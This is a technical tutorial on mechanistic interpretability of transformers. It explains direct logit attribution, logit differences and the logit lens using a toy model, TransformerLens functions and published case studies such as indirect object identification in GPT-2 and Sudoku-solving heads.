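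With an error of 49 percent, the size of a head's contribution shouldn't be read as the size of its direct effect. But this figure is for the logit of the correct next token alone, and the error may be smaller for a difference between two logits. A change in the divisor rescales whatever remains, and the remaining difference between two tokens is often much smaller than their logits. In the toy model, the error by the same measure is 121 percent for the logit of "Paris" and 21 percent for its lead over "Rome".

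*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 completes ranges of years, also gives some support for freezing the scale. It compared direct contributions with the effect of changing only the direct path from a component to the output. For the three most important neurons in one feedforward layer, the two methods gave essentially the same pattern across the possible years and differed only in magnitude. The frozen scale therefore seems more reliable for identifying which tokens a component favors than for measuring how strongly it favors them.

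Some components affect the logits mainly by changing the divisor, and freezing the scale misses this effect. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Replacing one neuron's activation with its average made the original model's predictions worse, but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. These neurons probably lengthen the residual stream vector, which increases the divisor and brings all the logits closer together, making the model less confident. The toy model's embedding has a similar but small effect. It contributes nothing to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" at the frozen scale, but removing it and recomputing the divisor raises the lead from 2.4 to 2.83.

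### Why a single logit is ambiguous

Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when each is divided by the total. A component that adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" could therefore raise the probability of "Paris", lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the component adds to the other logits. The toy model's embedding, for example, adds 0.4 to "Paris", but it also adds 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.6 to "the", so it doesn't favor "Paris" over either of them.

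Measuring probabilities would avoid this ambiguity, but a probability doesn't divide into fixed contributions. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

A logit difference removes the ambiguity and keeps the sum. The probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

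log(probability of Paris) - log(probability of Rome) = logit of Paris - logit of Rome

The toy model's logit difference of 2.4 means that "Paris" is about 11 times as likely as "Rome", since e^2.4 is about 11. Each component's contribution to this difference is the dot product of its output with the "Paris" row of W' minus the "Rome" row, which is (2, 0) - (0, 2) = (2, -2). *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) uses the same method for pairs of names.

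The other remedy is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary:

centered logit of token i = logit_i - (sum of all logits) / (number of tokens)

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) uses the centered logit as the quantity to explain, which is useful when the answer has no natural alternative. Subtracting the average row of W' from every row gives the centered logits and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A token's centered logit is the average difference between its logit and the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so in a real model nearly all of the comparisons are with implausible tokens.

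These choices give different pictures of the same run. All the contributions below are to "Paris", at the frozen scale:

| Component | Logit alone | Minus "Rome" | Minus "the" | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0 | -0.2 | -0.07 |
| Head 1.1 | -0.4 | -2.0 | -1.3 | -1.1 |
| Head 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Feedforward 1 | 0 | -0.8 | -0.6 | -0.47 |
| Head 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.13 |
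| Feedforward 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.27 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.93 |

Head 2.1 contributes twice as much as feedforward 2 to the "Paris" logit alone. The two contribute equally to the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits, and feedforward 2 contributes more to the difference between "Paris" and "the". Head 1.1 looks unimportant in the first column, but in the other columns it lowers the score for "Paris" more than any other component does.

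A logit difference also doesn't show how a component changes each logit. A component that adds 5 to the right name's logit and 3 to the wrong name's gets the same score as one that adds 2 to the right name's and nothing to the wrong name's. Lowering the wrong token's logit also counts as much as raising the right one's. For example, two thirds of feedforward 2's contribution to the logit difference against "Rome" comes from lowering the "Rome" logit. It makes sense to use a logit difference to find the important components, then look at how each one changes the two logits separately.

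Lieberum and colleagues faced this choice when they studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. Subtracting the average logit over the full vocabulary would credit components that only push down tokens other than the four letters, while subtracting the average over the four letters would hide components that help the model answer with a letter without favoring the correct one. They chose the four-letter average because they wanted to know how the model picks the right letter, but said a full investigation would need both.

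### Picking the comparison token

In a task built around two candidates, such as two names in a sentence, the comparison token is the wrong candidate. Ordinary text rarely has such a clear pair. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for pairs in the mistakes small Qwen3 models made on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. They found the first token where the output went wrong and compared it with the highest-ranked alternative that put the answer back on a correct path when substituted. They also required the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 higher, making that token at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, because low-precision arithmetic alone could shift logits by about 0.5.

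These rules produced a usable pair for 41 percent of the failures in mathematics and only 17 to 21 percent in the other tests. The remaining failures had no single logit difference that met the standard for explaining what went wrong, because some mistakes had several plausible corrections and others could not be corrected by changing one token.

If the analysis includes an intervention, the two tokens being compared should be fixed beforehand. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares the reference answer with the highest-scoring alternative in the unmodified run, and keeps that alternative even if another token scores higher after the intervention. Otherwise the measured change would combine the effect of the intervention with the effect of switching tokens. The comparison also works when the model answers incorrectly, because the logit difference can be negative.

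Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and a model may divide its probability between them. When both versions are likely, a logit difference that uses only one can miss some of the probability the model gives the word. Lieberum and colleagues worded the end of their prompts so that Chinchilla would concentrate its probability on one version of each letter.

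When several comparison tokens are reasonable, repeating the analysis with each shows which findings depend on the choice. In the toy model, head 1.1 lowers the logit of "Paris" relative to either rival, but whether head 2.1 or feedforward 2 contributes more depends on which rival we pick.

### Checking the sum in code

After normalization, you can still test the decomposition by comparing the column totals with the model's real logits or logit differences. The test also detects a forgotten gain or a divisor taken from the wrong position. If W' has been centered, each total should match the centered logit, while differences between tokens stay the same. The test can't detect swapped labels on two heads, since swapping terms doesn't change a sum.

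TransformerLens has functions for each step, documented in the code listing TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026). After `run_with_cache` has run the model and stored its activations, one of three functions splits the final stream:

- `decompose_resid` returns the embedding and the output of each attention and feedforward layer.
- `stack_head_results` returns the output of each head.
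- `get_full_resid_decomposition` returns the heads, the feedforward layers or their individual neurons, the embeddings, and a row for the accumulated biases.

Next, `logit_attrs` divides each part by the stored divisor and takes the dot product with the answer token's direction or, if the user supplies a comparison token, with the difference between the two tokens' directions. Its documentation warns that choosing these tokens is "both important and difficult" and recommends also looking at a component's effect on all tokens.

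`logit_attrs` already divides by the final normalization's scale, so setting `apply_ln=True` in the earlier step divides everything twice. It also leaves out the unembedding bias, which after folding includes the final normalization's bias, so the user must add the token's entry from that bias before comparing the sum with the real logit. In `stack_head_results`, the `incl_remainder` option adds a row for everything the heads don't account for. The function computes this row by subtracting the heads' total from the final stream, so the rows always add up to the stream, even if the head contributions are wrong.

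Older TransformerLens code may also need a change. The library's new way of loading models no longer folds or centers the weights by default (Larson 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The user has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` before using direct logit attribution or the logit lens, which otherwise give wrong results, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. Models that also normalize a component's output before adding it to the residual stream need further adjustments.

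## Reading the direct contributions of attention heads and feedforward layers

Once the parts add up to the model's logits, the remaining work is to choose prompts, rank the components and interpret what each one adds.

### The procedure

A suitable task has one right and one wrong answer, each a single token. The best-known example is indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject. Templates can produce thousands of such sentences with different names, places and objects. Each name should be the right answer equally often. If a component raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by the same amount in every sentence, it then adds to the logit difference in half of the prompts and subtracts from it in the other half, so the average keeps only effects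 that depend on the sentence.

The next step is to compute each layer's contribution at the last position of every prompt, then split the largest totals into heads or neurons. The 12-layer GPT-2 small has 25 of these totals and 144 heads. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) then examined neurons in 50 small models that classify elliptic curves by rank, because one feedforward layer contributed on average 7.5 times as much as an individual head, ignoring signs. A whole layer usually contributes more than a single head, so it is fairer to consider all the heads together, which accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in the output.

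Averaging over the prompts gives one number per component, which needs a measure of spread beside it because a mean of 0.5 can come from a head that adds 0.5 every time or from one that adds 5 on a tenth of the prompts. It also helps to average separately for each possible answer. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, did this for plus and minus signs that five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters wrote in the middle of calculations. They measured how much each feedforward layer favored the sign the model wrote over the other sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 favored whichever sign the model was writing, and it added about 3 logits to the lead of a plus in a matrix determinant. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 75 favored the minus whichever sign the model wrote, even when the model correctly wrote a plus. In an average over equal numbers of plus and minus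 signs, much of layer 75's contribution would cancel, and the layer would look unimportant.

Agarwal and colleagues call the Llama layer an amplifier and the Qwen layer a stamp, but a layer's label can change with the prompts. Layer 58 of Gemma-3-27B counted as a stamp on determinant problems the model got wrong, but as an amplifier on determinant problems it got right and on integration problems.

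The last step is to check which earlier tokens the heads with the largest contributions attend to. In the name task, this shows whether a head that favors "Mary" is reading from "Mary", from "John" or from neither. Splitting a head's contribution by source token is a safer guide than its attention weights. In the elliptic-curve models, for instance, the prime numbers that mattered most to the output did not receive the most attention.

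### Positive, negative and near-zero contributions

A positive contribution means the component directly raised the correct token's logit relative to the comparison token's, and a negative one means the reverse. A negative contribution isn't necessarily a mistake. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model that has been told not to use a particular word. Late feedforward layers raised the forbidden word's logit, while attention in layers 25 to 27 lowered it, so the negative contributions pushed the model toward following the instruction.

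When the model obeyed, the feedforward contribution was 9.7 and the attention contribution was -1.2. When it disobeyed, they were 12.4 and -0.8. The feedforward contributions differ by 2.7 and the attention contributions by only 0.4, so a stronger push toward the word contributed more to the failures than weaker resistance did. These figures are for a single logit, which is ambiguous for the reasons given earlier, and comparing the two outcomes is more informative than any one figure alone.

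Near-zero contributions are the hardest to interpret. The component may be inactive on these prompts. It may also raise both tokens' logits equally, which the separate logits would show, or favor different tokens on different prompts, which the spread across prompts would show. Or it may affect the answer only through later components, in which case its direct contributions don't reveal its role.

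*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* adds that a head's direct contribution can have the opposite sign from its full effect if a later head cancels what it wrote. A later feedforward layer can also turn a head's output that is unrelated to the answer token into one that points toward that token. Because this step is nonlinear, no linear readout of the earlier head's output can recover the effect.

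### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the name task the standard example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates and tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 of them. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

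The model is less accurate than this suggests, because the logit difference ignores every token except the two names. The right name's average probability was only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the right name was the same model's top prediction 79.7 percent of the time.

To find the heads with a direct effect, Wang and colleagues ran each sentence twice, once with its own names and once with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output with its output from the second run, but only along paths to the logits that avoid other heads. These paths can pass through later feedforward layers, so the method differs slightly from direct logit attribution. Only five heads had a large effect, all in the last three layers. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) pushed the logits toward the right name,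 while heads 10.7 and 11.10 pushed them toward the wrong one.

The three helpful heads put an average of 59 percent of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. In one of two tests of this, they compared a head's attention to a name with how far its output pointed along that name's row of W_U. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81.

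They also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They named these heads name movers. When they reversed the sign of the output for heads 10.7 and 11.10, the name was among the top five 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head. They named these two heads negative name movers.

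The full account includes 26 heads. Most have little direct effect, but some still matter because they affect other heads. For example, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 put about half of their attention from the end of the sentence on the second "John". Their outputs change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Without this change, the name movers would copy the wrong name more often.

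These four heads pass on both which name was repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that the position matters more. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes the task, the best formula for predicting the logit difference gives the position a weight of 2.31 and the name 0.99. A position in the sentence has no row in W_U, so a head can pass it on without directly raising or lowering either name's logit.

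### What later work changed

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers help the model hedge, which limits the penalty when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more specific explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the right answer has already appeared and the name movers predict it, so the head lowers its logit too.

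McDougall and colleagues used the weights to calculate the head's output for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7 percent of tokens, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. On real text, the same was true in 78 percent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token. Removing everything the head does except this suppression preserved 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions. The researchers don't explain precisely when the suppression starts or how strong it is. The head lowers the model's average loss, so its negative contribution in the name task is a side effect of behavior that is useful overall.

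*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads from their weights, without running any prompts. It confirmed the three name movers and both negative name movers, and found that these five heads also carry out many other mappings between words. It also found 21 other heads in GPT-2 small that copy names. Six of those were already known as backup heads, which take over when the name movers are disabled. Attribution on one set of prompts finds the heads that are active on those prompts, which may be a small part of the heads that could perform the same task.

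The explanation of how the heads solve the task together generalizes less well than the list of heads. Wang and colleagues described a three-step algorithm: find the names, drop any that are repeated and output the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, so that both names appear twice and the algorithm gives no answer. GPT-2 small still gave the right name the higher logit, by 2.1, compared with 3.5 on the original sentences. Nainani and colleagues found that all the original heads were responsible, with some extra connections between them.

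Chughtai and colleagues point out that the model must work out both that a name comes next and which name it is, but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" measures only the second.

### Feedforward layers and groups of related tokens

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can make sense of the tokens a feedforward neuron favors. The study sampled ten neurons from each layer of two models, a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students in natural language processing looked at the 30 tokens each neuron's output vector favored most and described any pattern shared by at least four of them. One GPT-2 vector favored "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another favored "which", "whose" and "whom".

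The students also annotated random vectors for comparison. The table gives the share of top tokens that fit a pattern. The first and last rows exclude patterns made up only of punctuation or very common words.

| What the students read | GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Outputs of whole feedforward layers | 11.8% | 19.7% |

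Random vectors scored well above zero, so people find some patterns in noise. A plausible list of tokens for one neuron is therefore weak evidence of what that neuron does. Whole layers were no easier to read than random vectors. A layer's output mixes many neurons, so its top tokens may not belong to any single group. The layer's contribution to a chosen logit difference is more useful than a list of its top tokens.

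The study also examined how tokens reach or lose first place in the ranking during a feedforward update, using the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each update of a 24-layer GPT-2. For tokens that rose to first place and stayed there, the highest contribution among the ten averaged 8.5 and the lowest -4.9. For tokens that fell from first place, these averages were 4.0 and -3.6, and the mean contribution was close to zero. Tokens fell mostly because the neurons raised other tokens, not because they lowered the leading one. This pattern was weaker in the last layers, where some neurons strongly lowered the leading token.

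To test these readings causally, Geva and colleagues picked ten output vectors that favored words such as "safe" and "thank" and kept their neurons active while GPT-2 generated text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. The change was in the direction expected from the readings, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

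### Factual recall as a sum of partial contributions

Several components can together single out one token even when each favors a group of tokens. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, -0.5 for 8 and -1.5 for 7. It is positive only for multiples of 6, although no single part tests for divisibility by 6.

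They argue that Pythia-2.8b recalls facts in this way. When a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, the heads that favor facts about the Colosseum and the heads that favor countries both raise the logit of "Italy". They classified a head as a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, on average over prompts with the same relation. They classified it as a relation head if the ratio was reversed, and as a mixed head otherwise.

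Subject heads often supply facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one of them raises the logit of "basketball" on "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Replacing the outputs of the leading relation heads with those from other prompts did not lower performance on average, which supports the claim that these heads don't depend on the subject. The feedforward layers at the last position behave like relation heads, raising the logits of many answers of the right kind without favoring the correct one.

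Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions, so their account covers successful recall of simple facts. Later papers have largely accepted it. For example, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) lists additive recall among the established findings, though this citation is not a new test of the result.

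Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, provide a more direct check with facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end in "Real Madrid", but with 2020 as the year it should end in "Juventus". They blocked attention between chosen tokens and swapped internal states between prompts in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that information about the year reached the last position by two routes. It either moved there directly or was first combined with the player's name at the name's tokens. For most prompts, the models used both routes, and their effects added up.

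The two studies found different roles for the feedforward layers. In Pythia-2.8b, these layers supplied only the general category, whereas Niwa and colleagues found that upper feedforward layers turn the year into a preference for the right team. The studies used different models and tested different facts, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. For now, it seems safer to treat the additive pattern as fairly general and the roles of heads and feedforward layers as specific to the model and the task.

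### Attention heads that rule out Sudoku digits

Attribution is easier to check when the rules of the task are known exactly. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Each of its 729 main tokens represents placing one digit in one cell. The model completely solved 97.5 percent of 150,000 new puzzles.

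They computed the heads' direct contributions at the point where the given digits end and the solution begins, over 6,400 puzzles. Many heads in the middle layers attended mainly to one part of the grid, such as a 3-by-3 box or three neighboring columns. For a head that covers three columns, they sorted the contributions by whether a digit was already in a given column. The head lowered the logits for placing a digit anywhere else in a column that already had it, and raised the logits for placing it there if the column didn't. Averaging over all digits would have mixed these opposite effects.

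To test this interpretation, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages and measured the logits of illegal placements, which repeat a digit. These logits rose in the part of the grid that each head covers and fell slightly in a comparable part that it doesn't cover.

| Head | Part of the grid | Change there | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | -0.17 |
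| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | -0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | -0.11 |

The changes include whatever later layers did in response, so they confirm the direction of the direct contributions but not their size.

The last feedforward layer, by contrast, has neurons that determine which cell the model fills next but not which digit goes there. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, and together they cover all 81 cells. Each neuron raises all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount, 3.0 logits on average, and barely affects other cells. In 98.8 percent of cases where a cell had only one possible digit, that digit already ranked first among the nine before this layer. The neurons' contribution would be near zero in a logit difference between two digits in the same cell, but it would show up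 in a difference between placements in two cells.

Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4, far more than the 3.0 calculated from the output weights alone. The likely reason is that a neuron's actual contribution is the weight-based figure multiplied by its activation, and Kniazev and Fijalkow selected only neurons whose activation rises by at least 3 when one digit remains.

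### Tracing conflicting instructions to their source

A chat model's system message, which the developer writes, is supposed to take priority over the user's message. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to find heads that reverse this order. Suppose the system message asks for answers in English and the user asks for French. The method takes the first token the model is about to write and splits each head's contribution to that token's logit between the two instructions. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, it multiplies the system instruction's value vectors by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25.

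On a benchmark of such conflicts, three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system message in 4 to 18 percent of cases before the change and in 70 to 92 percent after it. When "You must always follow this constraint" was added to the system message, the models followed it in at most 32 percent of cases, and the pattern of heads that favor the user barely changed.

The study also compared ways of choosing the heads. The results below show Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the simplest prompts, and the last column shows how often its output degenerated into repetition.

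| Heads changed | Followed the system message | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | – |
| Selected by direct contribution | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient | 83.8% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those not selected | 5.4% | 0.38% |

Changing only the heads that attribution left out did not help, which is good evidence that the direct contributions identify the right heads. The gradient method also includes a head's influence through later components but did no better, so these indirect effects seem to matter little for this selection. Changing every head improved accuracy as much as changing only the selected ones. The main benefit of selecting heads is that the model produces degenerate text less often.

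The method is less effective on a broader benchmark, where it raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 11 to 38 percent. The score stayed at zero on tests with instructions hidden in tool output. When the system and user messages agreed, so that an ideal method would change nothing, the average score fell by 2 points, and the scores on two safety tests fell by 7.5 and 8.6.

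## Reading the running total layer by layer with the logit lens

Direct logit attribution takes the finished sum apart. The logit lens stops the sum after a chosen layer and treats whatever has accumulated by then as the final state:

lens reading after layer l = softmax(W_U norm(x_l))

Here norm is the final normalization with its gain and bias. After the last layer, the reading is the model's actual output.

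### The toy model after each layer

The toy model's stream starts at (1, 1), whose RMS is 1. The logits are 2 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 3 for "the", so "the" leads. Layer 1 adds (0, 6), which takes the stream to (1, 7) and the RMS to 5. The logits, in the same order, are now 0.4, 2.8 and 2.4, so "Rome" leads. Layer 2 adds (6, -6), which takes the stream to (7, 1), and the RMS stays at 5. The final logits are 2.8, 0.4 and 2.4, so "Paris" leads.

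It is tempting to subtract one reading from the next to find out what a layer contributed. For layer 2 this works. The logit of "Paris" rises by 2.4, and head 2.1 and feedforward 2 contribute 1.6 and 0.8. For layer 1 it fails. The logit of "Paris" drops from 2 to 0.4, although that layer's contributions to "Paris" add up to zero. The drop comes from the divisor, which rose from 1 to 5. With s_l for the divisor of x_l, the logits change across layer l by

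W' (x_l - x_(l-1)) / s_l + W' x_(l-1) (1/s_l - 1/s_(l-1))

The first term is what the layer added. The second term rescales what was already there, and it disappears if both readings use the same divisor. Dividing every state by the frozen scale therefore makes the two methods agree. The embedding's logits become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the difference between any two readings equals the sum of the direct contributions made between them.

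The table compares the two scales. It includes the states halfway through each layer, after the heads have added their output but before the feedforward layer has added its own.

| State | Stream | RMS | Top token | Its probability, own scale | Its probability, frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 | the | 58% | 38% |
| Layer 1, after heads | (1, 5) | 3.6 | Rome | 54% | 49% |
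| Layer 1, complete | (1, 7) | 5 | Rome | 57% | 57% |
| Layer 2, after heads | (5, 5) | 5 | the | 58% | 58% |
| Layer 2, complete | (7, 1) | 5 | Paris | 57% | 57% |

Changing the scale changes the model's apparent confidence but not the ranking, because dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps their order. The effect is large in real models. According to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, the stream in GPT-2 XL grows exponentially with depth, so the frozen scale makes the probabilities in early readings look almost even. The standard lens uses each state's own scale, which also has a drawback. It gives (1, 1) and (5, 5) identical readings, although later layers would need to make an update five times as large to change the second reading by the same amount.

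The division is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of tokens only if the model adds no constants afterward. GPT-2's final normalization has a bias, which adds a constant to each token's logit regardless of the input, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out. At the frozen scale, the rest of the logit is small in early layers, so these constants have more influence there and can change the ranking.

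A common mistake is to normalize the last state twice. Many libraries return hidden states, the last of which has already gone through the final normalization, so normalizing it again applies the gain twice. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, report that this error distorted an earlier version of their study. The top token from the doubly normalized state matched the model's real one on only 16 to 88 percent of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100 percent after the correction. Comparing the last reading with the model's real output catches the mistake.

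### Where to read

Reading the toy model only after complete layers would give "the", then "Rome", then "Paris". This would miss that "the" briefly returns to first place in layer 2, after head 2.1 cancels the lead of "Rome" and before feedforward 2 creates the lead of "Paris". A halfway reading, taken between the heads and the feedforward layer, separates these two steps. The `incl_mid` option of the function `accumulated_resid`, documented in TransformerLens' *transformer lens.ActivationCache*, adds these halfway readings. Models that compute the heads and the feedforward layer in parallel have no halfway state to read.

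The lens also works at every token position, and the usual display is a grid with one column per position and one row per layer. Most studies use only the last position, where the model predicts the answer, but earlier positions can also be informative. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a likely next word after "Tower", so the state seems to contain information about the landmark that later positions can use.

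The lens is easiest to read when the expected answer is a single token. If a word spans several tokens, the lens shows only the first piece, and some tokenizers break characters into unreadable fragments. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its work on writing systems with the older Llama-2-13B because Llama 3 splits Devanagari letters into bytes.

### What to record

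Each reading is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is too much to look at directly. Researchers usually reduce it to one of five measures. Two need a definition. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

entropy = -(sum of p_i log2 p_i over all tokens i)

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. KL divergence compares a layer's probabilities, q, with the final ones, p:

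KL(final, layer) = sum of p_i log2(p_i / q_i) over all tokens i

Here are all five for the toy model, at each state's own scale.

| Measure | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | the | Rome | Paris | Close runners-up |
| Rank of "Paris" | tied 2nd | 3rd | 1st | How far apart the tokens are |
| Probability of "Paris" | 21% | 5% | 57% | Which tokens gained or lost instead |
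| Entropy, in bits | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Which tokens are likely |
| KL divergence, in bits | 0.47 | 1.79 | 0 | Which tokens differ |

Entropy doesn't change in layer 2, even though "Rome" and "Paris" swap ranks. The KL divergence shows that layer 1 moves the reading away from the final output, which entropy cannot show. In a large vocabulary, a token can also climb from rank 40,000 to rank 50 while its probability stays close to zero, so rank can show early progress that probability doesn't.

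Tracking rank or probability also requires choosing which token to follow. The model's final prediction always ranks first by the last layer, so only the layer where it reaches first place is informative. The correct answer may never rank first, so it is the better token to follow when studying errors.

A single prompt can also mislead. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the lens to philosophy students, one student tried "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranked highly in several layers before the prediction settled on "co". The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion about stereotypes from this result. Doing so would take many prompts and a comparison set in which the stereotype would not be expected to appear.

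### The first readings of GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The original plots left out the final normalization's gain and bias. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland". The next layers gave rough guesses, often of the right part of speech or style, which later layers refined. After "an aut", for example, the top guess was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess was first "million" and finally a comma, although the text continued with "billion". By the middle layers, the final choice was usually already among the top candidates.

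The input was much harder to find. Measured by KL divergence from the final output, the state after the first layer was already closer to the output than to the input, so the readings did not change gradually from resembling the current token to resembling the next one. nostalgebraist concluded that the model immediately discards the input and works on predictions from then on.

Copying seemed to contradict this. One test text had the phrase "when people say plasma" in its first sentence and stopped partway through the second, after "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers. To copy such a rare word, the model must have kept some record of it.

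A reader of the post then pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance. KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) differ, and the values between successive states don't add up like steps along a path. A large jump relative to the output therefore doesn't show an equally large jump away from the input. nostalgebraist added plots that compared each layer with the input, and these still showed a fast but far smaller change after the first layer. The input token often stayed at a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" stayed especially high. The corrected finding is that the input token quickly loses first place but often leaves a trace, which later layers may use for copying.

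### English words in multilingual models

The best-known application of the lens is testing whether multilingual models work in English internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 percent English. Their prompts, which contained no English, gave four French, German or Russian words with Chinese translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate. They used only words that are one token in both Chinese and English, so each reading directly gives the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent.

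In the 80-layer version of the model, neither word had noticeable probability through layer 40. Entropy in those layers was about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, entropy was 1 to 2 bits and the English word dominated. The Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese and English tokens rose together, so whether the English word comes first depends on the task.

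Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the stream lines up with the rows of W_U in general, on a scale where a typical row scores 100 percent. The score stayed near 20 percent until layer 70 and then rose to 30 percent, so during the English stage, most of the stream's content didn't show up in the logits. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and back.

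One objection is that the unembedding step favors some tokens whatever the state contains. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that a few dimensions of the stream, which take extreme values on at least half of all inputs, push the last layer's logits toward frequent tokens. Ruscio and Thompson also link a token's average logit across prompts to its frequency. In Llama-2, the most frequent words are English. A general preference for frequent tokens can't explain why "flower" appears, rather than some other common English word, when the prompt contains "fleur". But once the stream represents the idea of a flower, this preference could decide which language's word comes first. The lens can't show whether the preference for English comes from the state or the output matrix.

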